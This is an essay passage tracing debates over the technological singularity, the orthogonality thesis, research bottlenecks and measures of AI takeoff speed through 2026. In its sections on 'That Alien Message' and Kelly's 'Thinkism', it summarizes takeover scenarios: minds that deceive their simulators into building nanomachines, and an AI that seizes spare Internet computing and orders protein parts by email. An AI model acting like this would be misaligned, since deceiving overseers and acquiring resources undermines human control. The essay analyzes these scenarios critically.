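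Other problems, such as Nielsen's Succinct Circuit Value, are decidable but would take too long. Suppose the work on some problem doubles with each extra symbol in its description. A description of 400 symbols would then take about 10<sup>120</sup> steps, roughly the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. A civilization with a million times more computing power could handle only 20 more symbols. But such results apply to the hardest cases. A superintelligence might solve most of the cases it cared about, or find good enough answers, as chess programs do.

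The same difficulty affects the Capabilities version. A slip of paper with the correct 256-bit key to a stranger's encrypted files is physically possible, and anyone with a pencil could make one if they knew which of about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys to write. Nobody has proved that there isn't a shortcut to finding the key, but if there isn't, no civilization could deliberately produce the slip. Deutsch argues that people could bring about any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid, if they had the right knowledge. He can believe this and still deny that knowledge will ever be complete, because people might never get the knowledge that some changes require.

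Bostrom's conjecture holds up best against these objections, because it concerns only important basic capabilities and he had already allowed that some possible technology might be too hard to develop. But the words "important" and "basic" make it somewhat vague. If a civilization never managed to build something, a defender could always say that it wasn't basic or important.

### A reason to stop forecasting

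Nielsen was less worried about the Capabilities version than about what people concluded from it. Under what he called the *Defeatist Hypothesis*, new technologies will enable anything the laws of physics allow, so making predictions is pointless. He thought that even if the first half were true, it would leave "a tremendous amount to do", because people don't know very well what physics allows.

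Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in his early posts, by a different argument. Announcing his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that it explained "the futility of discussing Life After Singularity". Five days earlier he had told the list that if a problem could arise only after superhuman minds existed, people should leave it to those minds, who would find the solution simple and obvious. He called the singularity a "Great Boundary which we need not think beyond", and admitted that death played the same role for other people.

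His argument about delegation makes sense for problems that can wait, such as how to divide up a distant galaxy. But people have to settle some of the most important questions before the boundary, including what goals the first superhuman minds will have and who will control them. A superhuman mind might find these questions easy, but by then its makers would already have answered them, well or badly.

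The inference that Nielsen criticized fails for a simpler reason, which is that most possible things won't happen even if everything possible becomes available, so it is still worth asking which ones will. The claim that technology will reach its physical limits is also a very informative prediction. If superhuman minds merely know far more than people, there is even less excuse for giving up on prediction, because they would make mistakes and face unsolved problems that outsiders could sometimes identify. Vinge himself never stopped speculating about life after the singularity. In the statement to the list that Finney and colleagues preserve, he wrote that his definition left the form of the post-human world open, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so.

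### A way to forecast

Drexler used physical limits to forecast technology. He thought nobody could predict scientific discoveries, since predicting one in detail would mean making it. But an engineer can sometimes show that known laws allow a certain kind of machine before anyone has the tools to build it. People then know what to expect if progress continues, though not when.

In his comment for the 1998 colloquium, Bostrom went further and tried to forecast the end state. He called his proposal the *track hypothesis*:

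1. Superintelligences or posthumans will have technology powerful enough to make the world fit their values.
2. They won't change their most fundamental values.
3. For each value, some state of the world contains as much as possible of what that value favors. Bostrom called this state an *attractor*.
4. So once events have put one value in control, history is on a track that leads to the corresponding attractor.

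If Bostrom is right, predicting the distant future depends mostly on knowing what physics permits and which values will win, and little on knowing how technology will develop. He thought there might be only a few plausible candidates, namely the values held by many of the most influential people when the first superintelligence appeared. Matter in the colonized region of space would then gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take on the structure that best served the winning value.

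Bostrom acknowledged that people might know the winning value and still know little about the result. He asked what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible, and what the most blissful experiences would feel like. Limits on computation make the first question harder than he suggested. If finding the best arrangement of matter is intractable, the rulers of the future can't find it either. They would have to settle for a good arrangement, and two civilizations with the same values might settle for quite different ones.

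The hypothesis also requires somebody to be in control. If several powers with different values compete, the outcome depends on their strength and the bargains they make as well as on what each wants. Bostrom suspected there might not be several independent competitors, and he expected the creators of a superintelligence to pass on their own values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2014 he was much less confident that they would, and much of *Superintelligence* is about how hard it would be to give a machine the intended values.

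None of this requires complete knowledge. A civilization that wants to fill space with copies of something needs only good enough spacecraft and factories. Bostrom later estimated in *Superintelligence* that probes traveling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> stars before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of range. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The faster probes would reach some thirty times as many stars, but either speed would leave a civilization enormous room to spread. With weaker technology, the track hypothesis becomes a forecast of direction instead of an exact destination. Nielsen's method of ruling things out depends only on whether people have understood the limits correctly, so it needs no assumption about the extent of superhuman knowledge.

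### A reason to hurry

The Values version had the most practical consequences, because Yudkowsky used it to argue for building superintelligence quickly. The full argument, which he spread over several texts between 1996 and 1998, runs roughly like this:

1. Either some goal is objectively worth pursuing, or nothing is.
2. If there is such a goal, a superintelligence is much more likely than a person to find it.
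3. A superintelligence that knows the right goal will act on it.
4. If there is no such goal, then nothing that happens to humanity matters.
5. So people should create a superintelligence as soon as possible, and should not try to give it goals of their own.

For the first step, Yudkowsky traced ordinary goals back to their reasons. In his example from December 1996, someone crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. The itch is unpleasant only because evolution made it so. A mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. Since he couldn't work out what it was, he adopted an interim goal of finding it through the singularity. In the announcement of his essay, he put this as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

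The argument depends mostly on its third step. Yudkowsky argued in *Singularity Analysis* that arbitrary goals have nothing to support them except themselves. As a mind repeatedly redesigned itself, it would eventually lose any such goal for good, but it would keep rediscovering goals that had good reasons behind them. He thought there was an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the logical goals were certain to prevail, at least in AIs that people could design. In his list of possible futures, he rated it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with arbitrary goals, such as ones people had programmed into them. He also warned that trying to program such goals would be incredibly dangerous, and advised AI designers never to control an AI "except with truthful logic".

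Even so, Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't "the vaguest idea" whether superintelligences would consider humans valuable. If they didn't, and had a use for human atoms, everyone would die. He accepted this because he thought a superintelligence would kill people only for a good reason. In his colloquium comment he also considered the view that morality depends on the observer and comes from evolution instead of logic. If that view was right, he admitted, "I could be suicidally wrong". So he had seen the main objection in 1998, but he gave priority to rational goals even when they were only hypothetical.

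Bostrom rejected the third step in the same colloquium. He called it a mistake to think that any sufficiently intelligent being will rebel and choose some worthy purpose. At most, he argued, that might be a law of human psychology, and a superintelligence need not have a human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it. He later gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

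The park-bench example shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose there are moral truths and the bench-maker learns them all, including that filling the universe with benches is wrong. It will stop only if it cares about doing right, and nobody built it to care about that. The machine also chooses its own redesigns and judges each one by how many benches it expects to result, so a version that lost interest in benches would score very badly. This counts against the answer Yudkowsky would have given, that the bench goal would disappear during some redesign.

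By the 2000s Yudkowsky was making this argument himself. On his website, he argues that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep their original motivations. He gives the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that made him want to. On the same site, he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

He described the change in a series of posts on *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. It began around 2000, when he asked himself what an AI should do if there turned out to be no objective morality. He had previously thought that nothing would matter in that case. But people would still care whether they lived or died, so it made sense to have a plan, and any plan would require the designers to give the AI some goals. At first he treated this as a precaution against an unlikely possibility. Over the next few years he came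 to think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world toward some outcomes rather than others, and becoming better at this doesn't determine which outcomes a mind will aim for.

In a May 2004 update to his theory, Yudkowsky treated defining "Friendliness" as one of the hard problems that designers had to solve before they could safely build a superintelligence. He warned that the word "superintelligence" was misleading and preferred "Really Powerful Optimization Process". Someone with this view has good reason to want more time, whereas in 1996 he had thought that every year of delay only postponed the answer.

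The case for haste would have been weaker if superintelligences were expected to have moral knowledge that was much better than ours but incomplete. Even if they acted on that knowledge, as Yudkowsky expected, they might make a moral mistake and have the power to impose it on everyone. People would want a way to notice the mistake and object, and would want it in place before the machines became too powerful to correct.

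## Whether thinking faster could deliver that knowledge at once

People would have time to set up such a safeguard only if superhuman minds took a while to learn. Even incomplete knowledge would transform the world if it arrived within days. Writers who expected it that soon believed thinking was the slow part of discovery, while their critics believed most of the delay came from experiments, money and other people.

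### Simulation in place of trial and error

Vinge argued that progress would be fast because machines could run simulations much faster than brains do, just as brains can test ideas faster than natural selection can. In evolution, "the world acts as its own simulator" (Vinge 1993, *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his paper), so each test takes at least a generation.

Finney added that machine simulations would also be larger and more detailed than human ones. In a post that Finney and colleagues include, he cited Deep Blue, which could look at billions of chess positions. He supposed that simulations had to pass some threshold of quality before they mattered much. If so, it would not be surprising that computers had done little to speed up progress by 1998.

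Chess is an unusually favorable example, though. Its rules describe the game completely, so a simulated position behaves exactly like a real one. A simulated cell behaves like a real cell only if the programmer has the biology right, and someone has to discover that biology first. So faster simulation helps people work out the consequences of what they already know, but it can't replace new observations.

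Vinge himself thought that a merely fast mind, locked up with only limited access to outside data, would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like about 57,000 years.

### What "That Alien Message" assumes

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that a fast enough mind would need very little data. People on an Earth much like ours see stars grow brighter or dimmer, one star each second, and treat the changes as binary digits. After a month and a half they have 4,194,304 digits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 digits in each cell. A new grid arrives every ten years, and statisticians, physicists and cryptographers study the grids in between. The physicists work out that the grids are pictures of objects moving in a five-dimensional space. After the third grid they have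 a good theory of how the objects move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The senders are rather dim beings who are apparently running this Earth as a computer simulation. The humans talk them into providing Internet access, solve the senders' equivalent of protein folding, and trick one of them into mixing molecules that assemble into nanomachines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the senders, so the humans think about 60 billion times as fast.

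Yudkowsky drew the moral that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. His story depends on several assumptions:

- The thinkers are a whole civilization with an average IQ of 140, where one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and they have ten years for each frame.
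- The signal is regular, repetitive and free of noise, and the physics behind it is fairly simple.
- Once the humans are online, they can read the senders' physics papers, so they get the results of experiments they never had to do.
- The senders already have laboratories that make molecules to order.
- Designs that the humans have tested only in simulation work in reality, with no failed batches along the way.
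- The senders never suspect anything.

The first assumption requires much faster thinking than most writers had in mind. An ordinary webcam records about 30 frames a second, so a civilization would have to think about ten billion times faster than ours to have ten years between frames. At a million times human speed, the next frame would arrive after about nine hours.

Thinking of a theory is also different from knowing that it is true. Over a fall of one meter, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by a billionth of a meter at most, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be a hypothesis under consideration, and perhaps not the leading one. In his story, some of the best minds on Earth work on the first grid for ten years and are left with two theories. One involves the five-dimensional space, and the other treats the grid as a *cellular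 automaton*, an array of cells that change according to fixed rules. They cannot tell which theory is right until the second grid begins to arrive. Its first 128 digits, which take about two minutes to arrive, are enough to decide.

Yudkowsky knew that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, one binary digit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. By that standard four million digits are an enormous amount of evidence, and he was right that people rarely come close to the limit. But he also noted that data provide no information about anything they aren't correlated with. A video of a falling apple contains plenty of evidence about gravity and practically none about why human cells age.

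### Experiments, money and people

Four months after Yudkowsky's story, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published the essay *Thinkism* (2008) on the blog The Technium. The title is his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he attacked. He quoted a scenario from Yudkowsky's institute in which a new AI takes over the Internet's unused computing power within hours and solves protein folding in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories that make short proteins, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a nanodevice. Even in this scenario, the AI spends most of its time waiting for the courier. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

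Kelly argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks. Researchers could speed up a simulated cell, but they would still have to check it against real cells, which grow at their usual pace. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, and hoped the effect would be significant, but he expected no instant discoveries in the first "minute, hour, day or year".

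Kelly overstated his case when he wrote that much smarter physicists would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 by thinking about known physics, although experimenters at CERN did not find it until 2012. Physicists can sometimes gain firm knowledge from old facts alone, as they did when they derived the rule against copying quantum states. His argument was stronger for living things, because established theory settles much less about them.

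Progress on protein folding supported both sides. By 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, and much faster. Yudkowsky's institute was right that a clever program could do this. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over roughly fifty years, the kind of data Kelly said an AI would need.

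More's second objection in the 1998 colloquium was that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to act on what it knew, so it would mostly have to work at their speed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work. He thought purely intellectual advances might face fewer such delays. He also made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology when the superintelligence arrived.

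Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, put the objection more briefly, writing that "a simple resistive term" in the equations can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. A group that shot ahead of everyone else would still depend on the rest for physical necessities. Chislenko mentioned that strict safety requirements for software used in nuclear power plants or heart transplants would also cause delays, however quickly a machine could produce it.

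Finney's "social shear", in which laboratories advance faster than the rest of society, fits these objections. He blamed the lag on people's natural conservatism and the huge amount of existing technology they would have to replace. But in his picture the knowledge still arrives very quickly. His argument and most of More's are therefore reasons to doubt a sudden change in how people live, but they don't rule out a sudden growth in what somebody knows. Kelly's argument is a stronger objection to that growth, because nobody can learn an experiment's result until the experiment is finished.

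### Ways to shorten the wait

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that superhuman minds could choose better experiments and run them faster, more efficiently, and in parallel.

Choosing better experiments might help most, since a more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what others would need a thousand to learn. The essay's evidence that people overlook things is that several ancient civilizations had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, yet the first recorded flight was in 1783. In such cases, the delay was in thinking of the idea. It is harder to know how many equally simple ideas remain in fields where thousands of professionals are looking for them.

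The essay's other evidence is less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon from a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits of information. But they already knew what Napoleon looked like, and nobody could learn an unfamiliar face from so little information.

Running many experiments at once is already common. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemicals at a time. This speeds up a search through many candidates but does not shorten a single long test. A study that follows laboratory mice for their whole lives takes two or three years, however many mice it uses. Total time also depends on the number of rounds, because researchers often need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Ten six-month rounds take five years, but a researcher who guessed well enough to need only two rounds would finish in one year.

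Experimenters can also save time by working on a smaller scale. In the essay's example, they drop a microscopic grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the tower takes about 3.4 seconds, and reducing the height by a factor of a million reduces that time by a factor of only a thousand. But nobody could learn how a whole human heart ages from a sample of ten cells.

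Simulation can replace some tests. Engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave from laws that earlier experiments established, so they don't build a trial version of every bridge. *Think Twice* argues that superintelligences would likewise need to verify each part of a model only once and could then use it at any speed, though it concedes that the verification would still require physical experiments. It also argues that human "calendar time" would mean no more to a superintelligence than a squirrel's sense of time means to people. But understanding a process better doesn't necessarily make it faster. A forester knows far more about oaks than a squirrel does, but has to wait just as long for an acorn to become a tree.

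The reply to More is that nanotechnology could remove the delay in making things. Bostrom argued in the colloquium that a superintelligence should be able to develop it quickly. He also thought the most extreme possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days, would require it. But somebody would have to build the first fast factory with slow tools. If each order from a laboratory takes two days, an AI that succeeds on the third attempt waits six days, while one that needs 300 attempts, each depending on the previous result, waits more than a year and a half. Even a perfect factory wouldn't speed up the aging of cells or a government's approval of a medical trial.

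*Think Twice* gives one historical example of a general speedup, the Second World War, when countries rapidly developed radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and computers. By the essay's admittedly subjective guess, innovation was three or four times as fast as before. An AI could copy itself and never tire, so it might do much better than wartime governments. But a three- or fourfold speedup falls far short of ten years of progress in a weekend.

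### The bottleneck calculation

How much these replies help depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose that a research program would take people ten years, and that a share *f* of that time goes to things that keep their usual pace, such as growing cells or waiting for permission. If everything else runs *s* times faster, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*].

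However large *s* is, this can't exceed 1/*f*. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. With *s* equal to a million, the results are:

| Share at its usual pace (*f*) | Time for the ten-year program | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 years | 2 times |
| 10 percent | 1 year | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 37 days | 100 times |
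| 0.1 percent | 3.7 days | About 1,000 times |
| None | 5 minutes | 1 million times |

Thinking faster soon saves little more time. When *f* is 10 percent, a mind a thousand times faster than a person finishes in a year and three days, and one a million times faster finishes only about three days sooner. So even if Vinge and Yudkowsky were right about how fast machines would think, they could still be wrong about how fast machines would make discoveries.

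The value of *f* isn't fixed, because every reply in *Think Twice* is a way of reducing the waiting. Suppose half of the ten years goes to experiments. If a superintelligence needs only a tenth of those experiments, the program takes six months. To finish in under four days, it would have to cut the experimental time by a factor of 500. That might be possible in a field where researchers mostly test bad ideas one after another, but it would be impossible where a single necessary experiment takes a year.

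This is a particular problem for the claim that superhuman minds would soon know *everything*, because they would have to wait for the slowest answer. If nobody can tell from Earth whether a planet a hundred light-years away has life, someone has to send a probe, and getting an answer will take at least 200 years. A commenter on *Think Twice* similarly argued that the slowest parts of an accelerating civilization would hold back the rest, and gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, since there is no Moore's law for particle accelerators.

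### Mathematics, biology and software

Fast thinking should help most in mathematics, because a proof follows from its premises alone. A machine that already knew the premises would not have to wait for observations. If nothing else slowed it down, it could finish ten years of a mathematician's work in five minutes, the time given in the last row of the table.

Somebody still has to check the results, though. If a machine wrote 600 papers in a day and each took an expert a month to check, checking them all would take 50 years of expert work. Writing the proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step, would greatly reduce that work, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. So even in mathematics, *f* isn't zero until people trust machines to do the checking.

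In biology, it is harder to separate the machine's contribution from earlier laboratory work, so the answer depends on whether the time spent on that work is counted. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape quickly, but it learned from measurements collected over about half a century. An AI that made a discovery from a laboratory's existing results would also look very fast, because the measurements had already been made. For a question on which nobody had collected any data, it would have to wait for the measurements.

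Bottlenecks arise even in software, which needs no cells or colliders and might seem almost as favorable as mathematics. When AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, total training time fell by only about 1 percent. By the formula above, that calculation took up about 5 percent of the training time, and *f* was about 95 percent. Making the calculation infinitely fast would have shortened the training by only about 5 percent.

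The same arithmetic applies to programming. Suppose that writing code is 40 percent of the work behind a new program, and that testing, reviewing and planning are the rest. Infinitely fast coding would make the whole job only about 1.7 times as fast. More capable systems could also take over much of the rest, which would lower *f*. They would have more trouble increasing the time people have to try new programs, so finished software might pile up unused, like the ideas from Finney's laboratories.

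## How to tell a fast takeoff from a slow one, and what the record shows

The bottleneck formula depends on *f*, and nobody knows *f* for research as a whole. Direct evidence about takeoff speed would help more, but people first have to agree on what to measure. Bostrom defined takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but two observers could watch the same machines and disagree by years about when either point was reached.

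### Tests that an observer could apply

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, but world output now grows by around 3 percent and takes more than twenty years to double. So the test has not given a result yet, and might never do so. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes a category called "no takeoff", for people who doubt that AI will push growth as high as about 30 percent a year. They can point out that growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the Internet.

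Christiano's test measures how abrupt a takeoff is, not how long it lasts. In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied it to the past by asking whether output had ever doubled in *n* years without first doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming, and had probably never before doubled in 24,000 years or less. These early estimates are very rough. If they are right, the Industrial Revolution counts as slow, but the rise of farming was too abrupt to count as slow even though it lasted thousands of years.

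A slow takeoff in this sense could still surprise most people. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, an online post, supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, world output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI made up only about 1 percent of the economy at the start of the four years, and 10 percent halfway through.

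If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only half of human output. World output would have grown by much less than a factor of two over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

A report from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, measures takeoff by what AI can do rather than by what the economy produces. Under its definition, takeoff runs from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. An observer using this test needn't wait for businesses to adopt AI, but has to judge what it *could* do. The result also depends on which tasks are counted. If AI learns to do AI research sooner than most office work, a takeoff measured on research alone will start earlier and may last longer.

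AI Impacts (2020) measured how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to better than the best human at individual tasks. People would have years to get used to machines that are merely useful if this took decades, but almost no time if it took months.

The measure closest to Good's argument is how much faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. A factor of 2 means a year's progress takes six months. This measure should give the earliest sign of an intelligence explosion, because the feedback starts inside AI companies. It is also the hardest to observe, since nobody can run the same year again without AI.

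These tests can give different results for the same events. Suppose an AI begins as a novice at scientific research in year 0 and overtakes the best human researchers in year 20. Over the next year, it goes from making AI research 2 times as fast to making it 30 times as fast, and by year 21 it far exceeds people in nearly every field. Factories, laws and customers adapt slowly, so world output doubles between years 24 and 28 but doesn't double within a single year until year 31.

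| Test | What an observer records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's definition | One year from human level to superintelligence | Moderate |
| World output | A four-year doubling by year 28, a one-year doubling in year 31 | Slow |
| Crossing the human range in research | 20 years | Slow |
| Speedup of AI research | From 2 to 30 times within a year | Fast |

If governments kept AI out of most industries until year 30 and then let it in all at once, output might double in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period. The takeoff would then count as fast by Christiano's test, even though the machines had developed the same way as they would have without the restrictions.

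### Predictions with dates

Predictions of when superhuman AI will arrive are easier to score, provided their authors said what would count as arrival. Good gave several dates, which Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a study of old AI forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, and by 1970 he predicted one around 1994, give or take ten years.

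All these dates passed without such a machine. The 1965 prediction may have been reasonable when he made it, since "more probable than not" allows for failure, but nothing in 2000 came close to surpassing people at every intellectual activity. Between 1962 and 1970, he also postponed his expected date by sixteen years.

Other scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The largest group was right, unless the language models of 2022 count as having adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser also describes an early forecast that included a takeoff. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would reach average human intelligence in three to eight years and genius level a few months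 later. Minsky denied having said it, so it would be unfair to count it against him.

Vinge's 1993 paper contains two predictions with different deadlines. His thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in March 2023 without any machine that surpassed people in general intelligence. He also expected superhuman intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. No such machine appeared before 2005, so this prediction could still come true by the end of 2030.

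One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was a person working closely with a computer. But he thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already "max any written intelligence test." If that counts as superhuman, what he predicted within thirty years already existed, so this route is a poor defense of his prediction.

Nobody can score Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate, because its conditions never came about. His five-year version assumed brain-level computing power and a Manhattan Project, which he never got. His ten-year version, in the post that Finney and colleagues include, needed only a substantial fraction of the Internet as it then was, with no technical progress outside his own field. He concluded that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". Nobody tried that version either. AI companies have since spent far more than the Manhattan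 Project cost and used far more computing power than most estimates of the brain's, and they have taken longer than five years. This is only weak evidence that he was too optimistic, because they trained neural networks on huge amounts of data, while he had in mind a carefully designed seed AI.

These failures concern arrival dates, so they don't count against a fast takeoff, but they are a reason to be careful with forecasts that agree with each other. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups, including the circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s.

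### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human player. It counts from 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo points, though that figure has no clear source, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest human rating. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but a program can win one match without being the stronger player overall. At the average rate of 43 points a year, going from an average player (1500) to a professional (2200) would take about 16 years. Programs gained about 650 more points by 2020, at nearly the same rate.

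AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020). The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs had passed human beginners by 1987, though that date rests partly on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in tournaments. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. But most of those decades went into getting from beginner to strong amateur. AlphaGo had first beaten a professional, the European champion, in October 2015, only about a year and a half before it beat Ke Jie.

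The time AI takes to cross the range of human ability varies a great deal by task. According to AI Impacts, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying ImageNet photographs.

Chess and Go support the case for a gradual takeoff, because machines played within the range of human skill for decades before surpassing the best players. But neither case involved the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument, in which a machine improves itself, so both are weak evidence about how fast such a machine would progress.

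### Measures from 2026

Recent measurements cover a much wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the top score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, it rose about 16 points a year. So progress sped up around 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since.

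In a runaway, the curve should keep getting steeper, and this one hasn't. But the size of an index point, like that of an Elo point, is arbitrary, so the line could be straight even if progress is accelerating in something people care about more.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of its Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The January figures implied that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months. All these estimates show acceleration, but by different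 amounts. If doubling times keep shrinking, growth is faster than exponential, but as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, such growth needn't reach infinity at any date.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks weren't long enough to measure anything above 16 hours reliably. If horizons keep doubling every four months from there, they will reach 128 hours a year later, or about three working weeks. If the doubling time falls to two months, they will reach 1,024 hours in the same period, or about half a working year. The debate over takeoff speed is about this difference, but METR's tasks as they stood in May couldn't distinguish the two cases.

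Most evidence on the speedup of AI research comes from the companies that do the research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

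Even if the 26 percent figure is right, the bottleneck formula implies that research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if AI did its share instantly. This fits Anthropic's own finding, in September 2026, of no sustained twofold acceleration. Because the largest gains in the formula come as the last human work disappears, the speedup could stay small for a long time and then rise steeply. The calculation is crude because it leaves out projects that nobody would have attempted without AI and treats AI-led work as instantaneous.

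Other company figures need similar care. 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from single digits in January 2025. But writing code is only part of research. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Help Net Security added in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

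### A clock with no agreed start

Early AI researchers believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would also capture the core of human thought, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. If they had been right, machines would have reached human level in every field at about the same time, giving a clear point from which to time the takeoff. Instead, computers passed the best humans at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at an AI company, while people still led most of its research.

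The length of a takeoff can depend heavily on the starting point. Suppose machines reach human level in the first field in 2006 and in the last in 2036, with the other fields spread evenly in between, and that they take another five years in each field to far surpass the best humans. If the takeoff ends when they have done so in 90 percent of fields, it ends in 2038. It lasts 32 years counting from the first field to reach human level, 17 years counting from the point when half the fields have, and two years counting from the last. Requiring human ability in *every* field before calling a machine human-level therefore tends to make a takeoff look fast, because most of the progress happens before the counting starts.

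Several AI company leaders said in August 2026 that the singularity had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). They meant the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. Computers had already met that weak standard by 1998, if Damien Sullivan was right about chip design. The leaders also had an interest in making their products sound momentous.

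### Two readings of the same record

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, argued against a fast takeoff in 2014, in posts that included *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. Hertling's reply, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations from a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely enough. Naam thought the evidence of 2026 supported his view. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he argued that the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks from inside the company had been flat. Those scores should be rising if AI were about to take over AI research.

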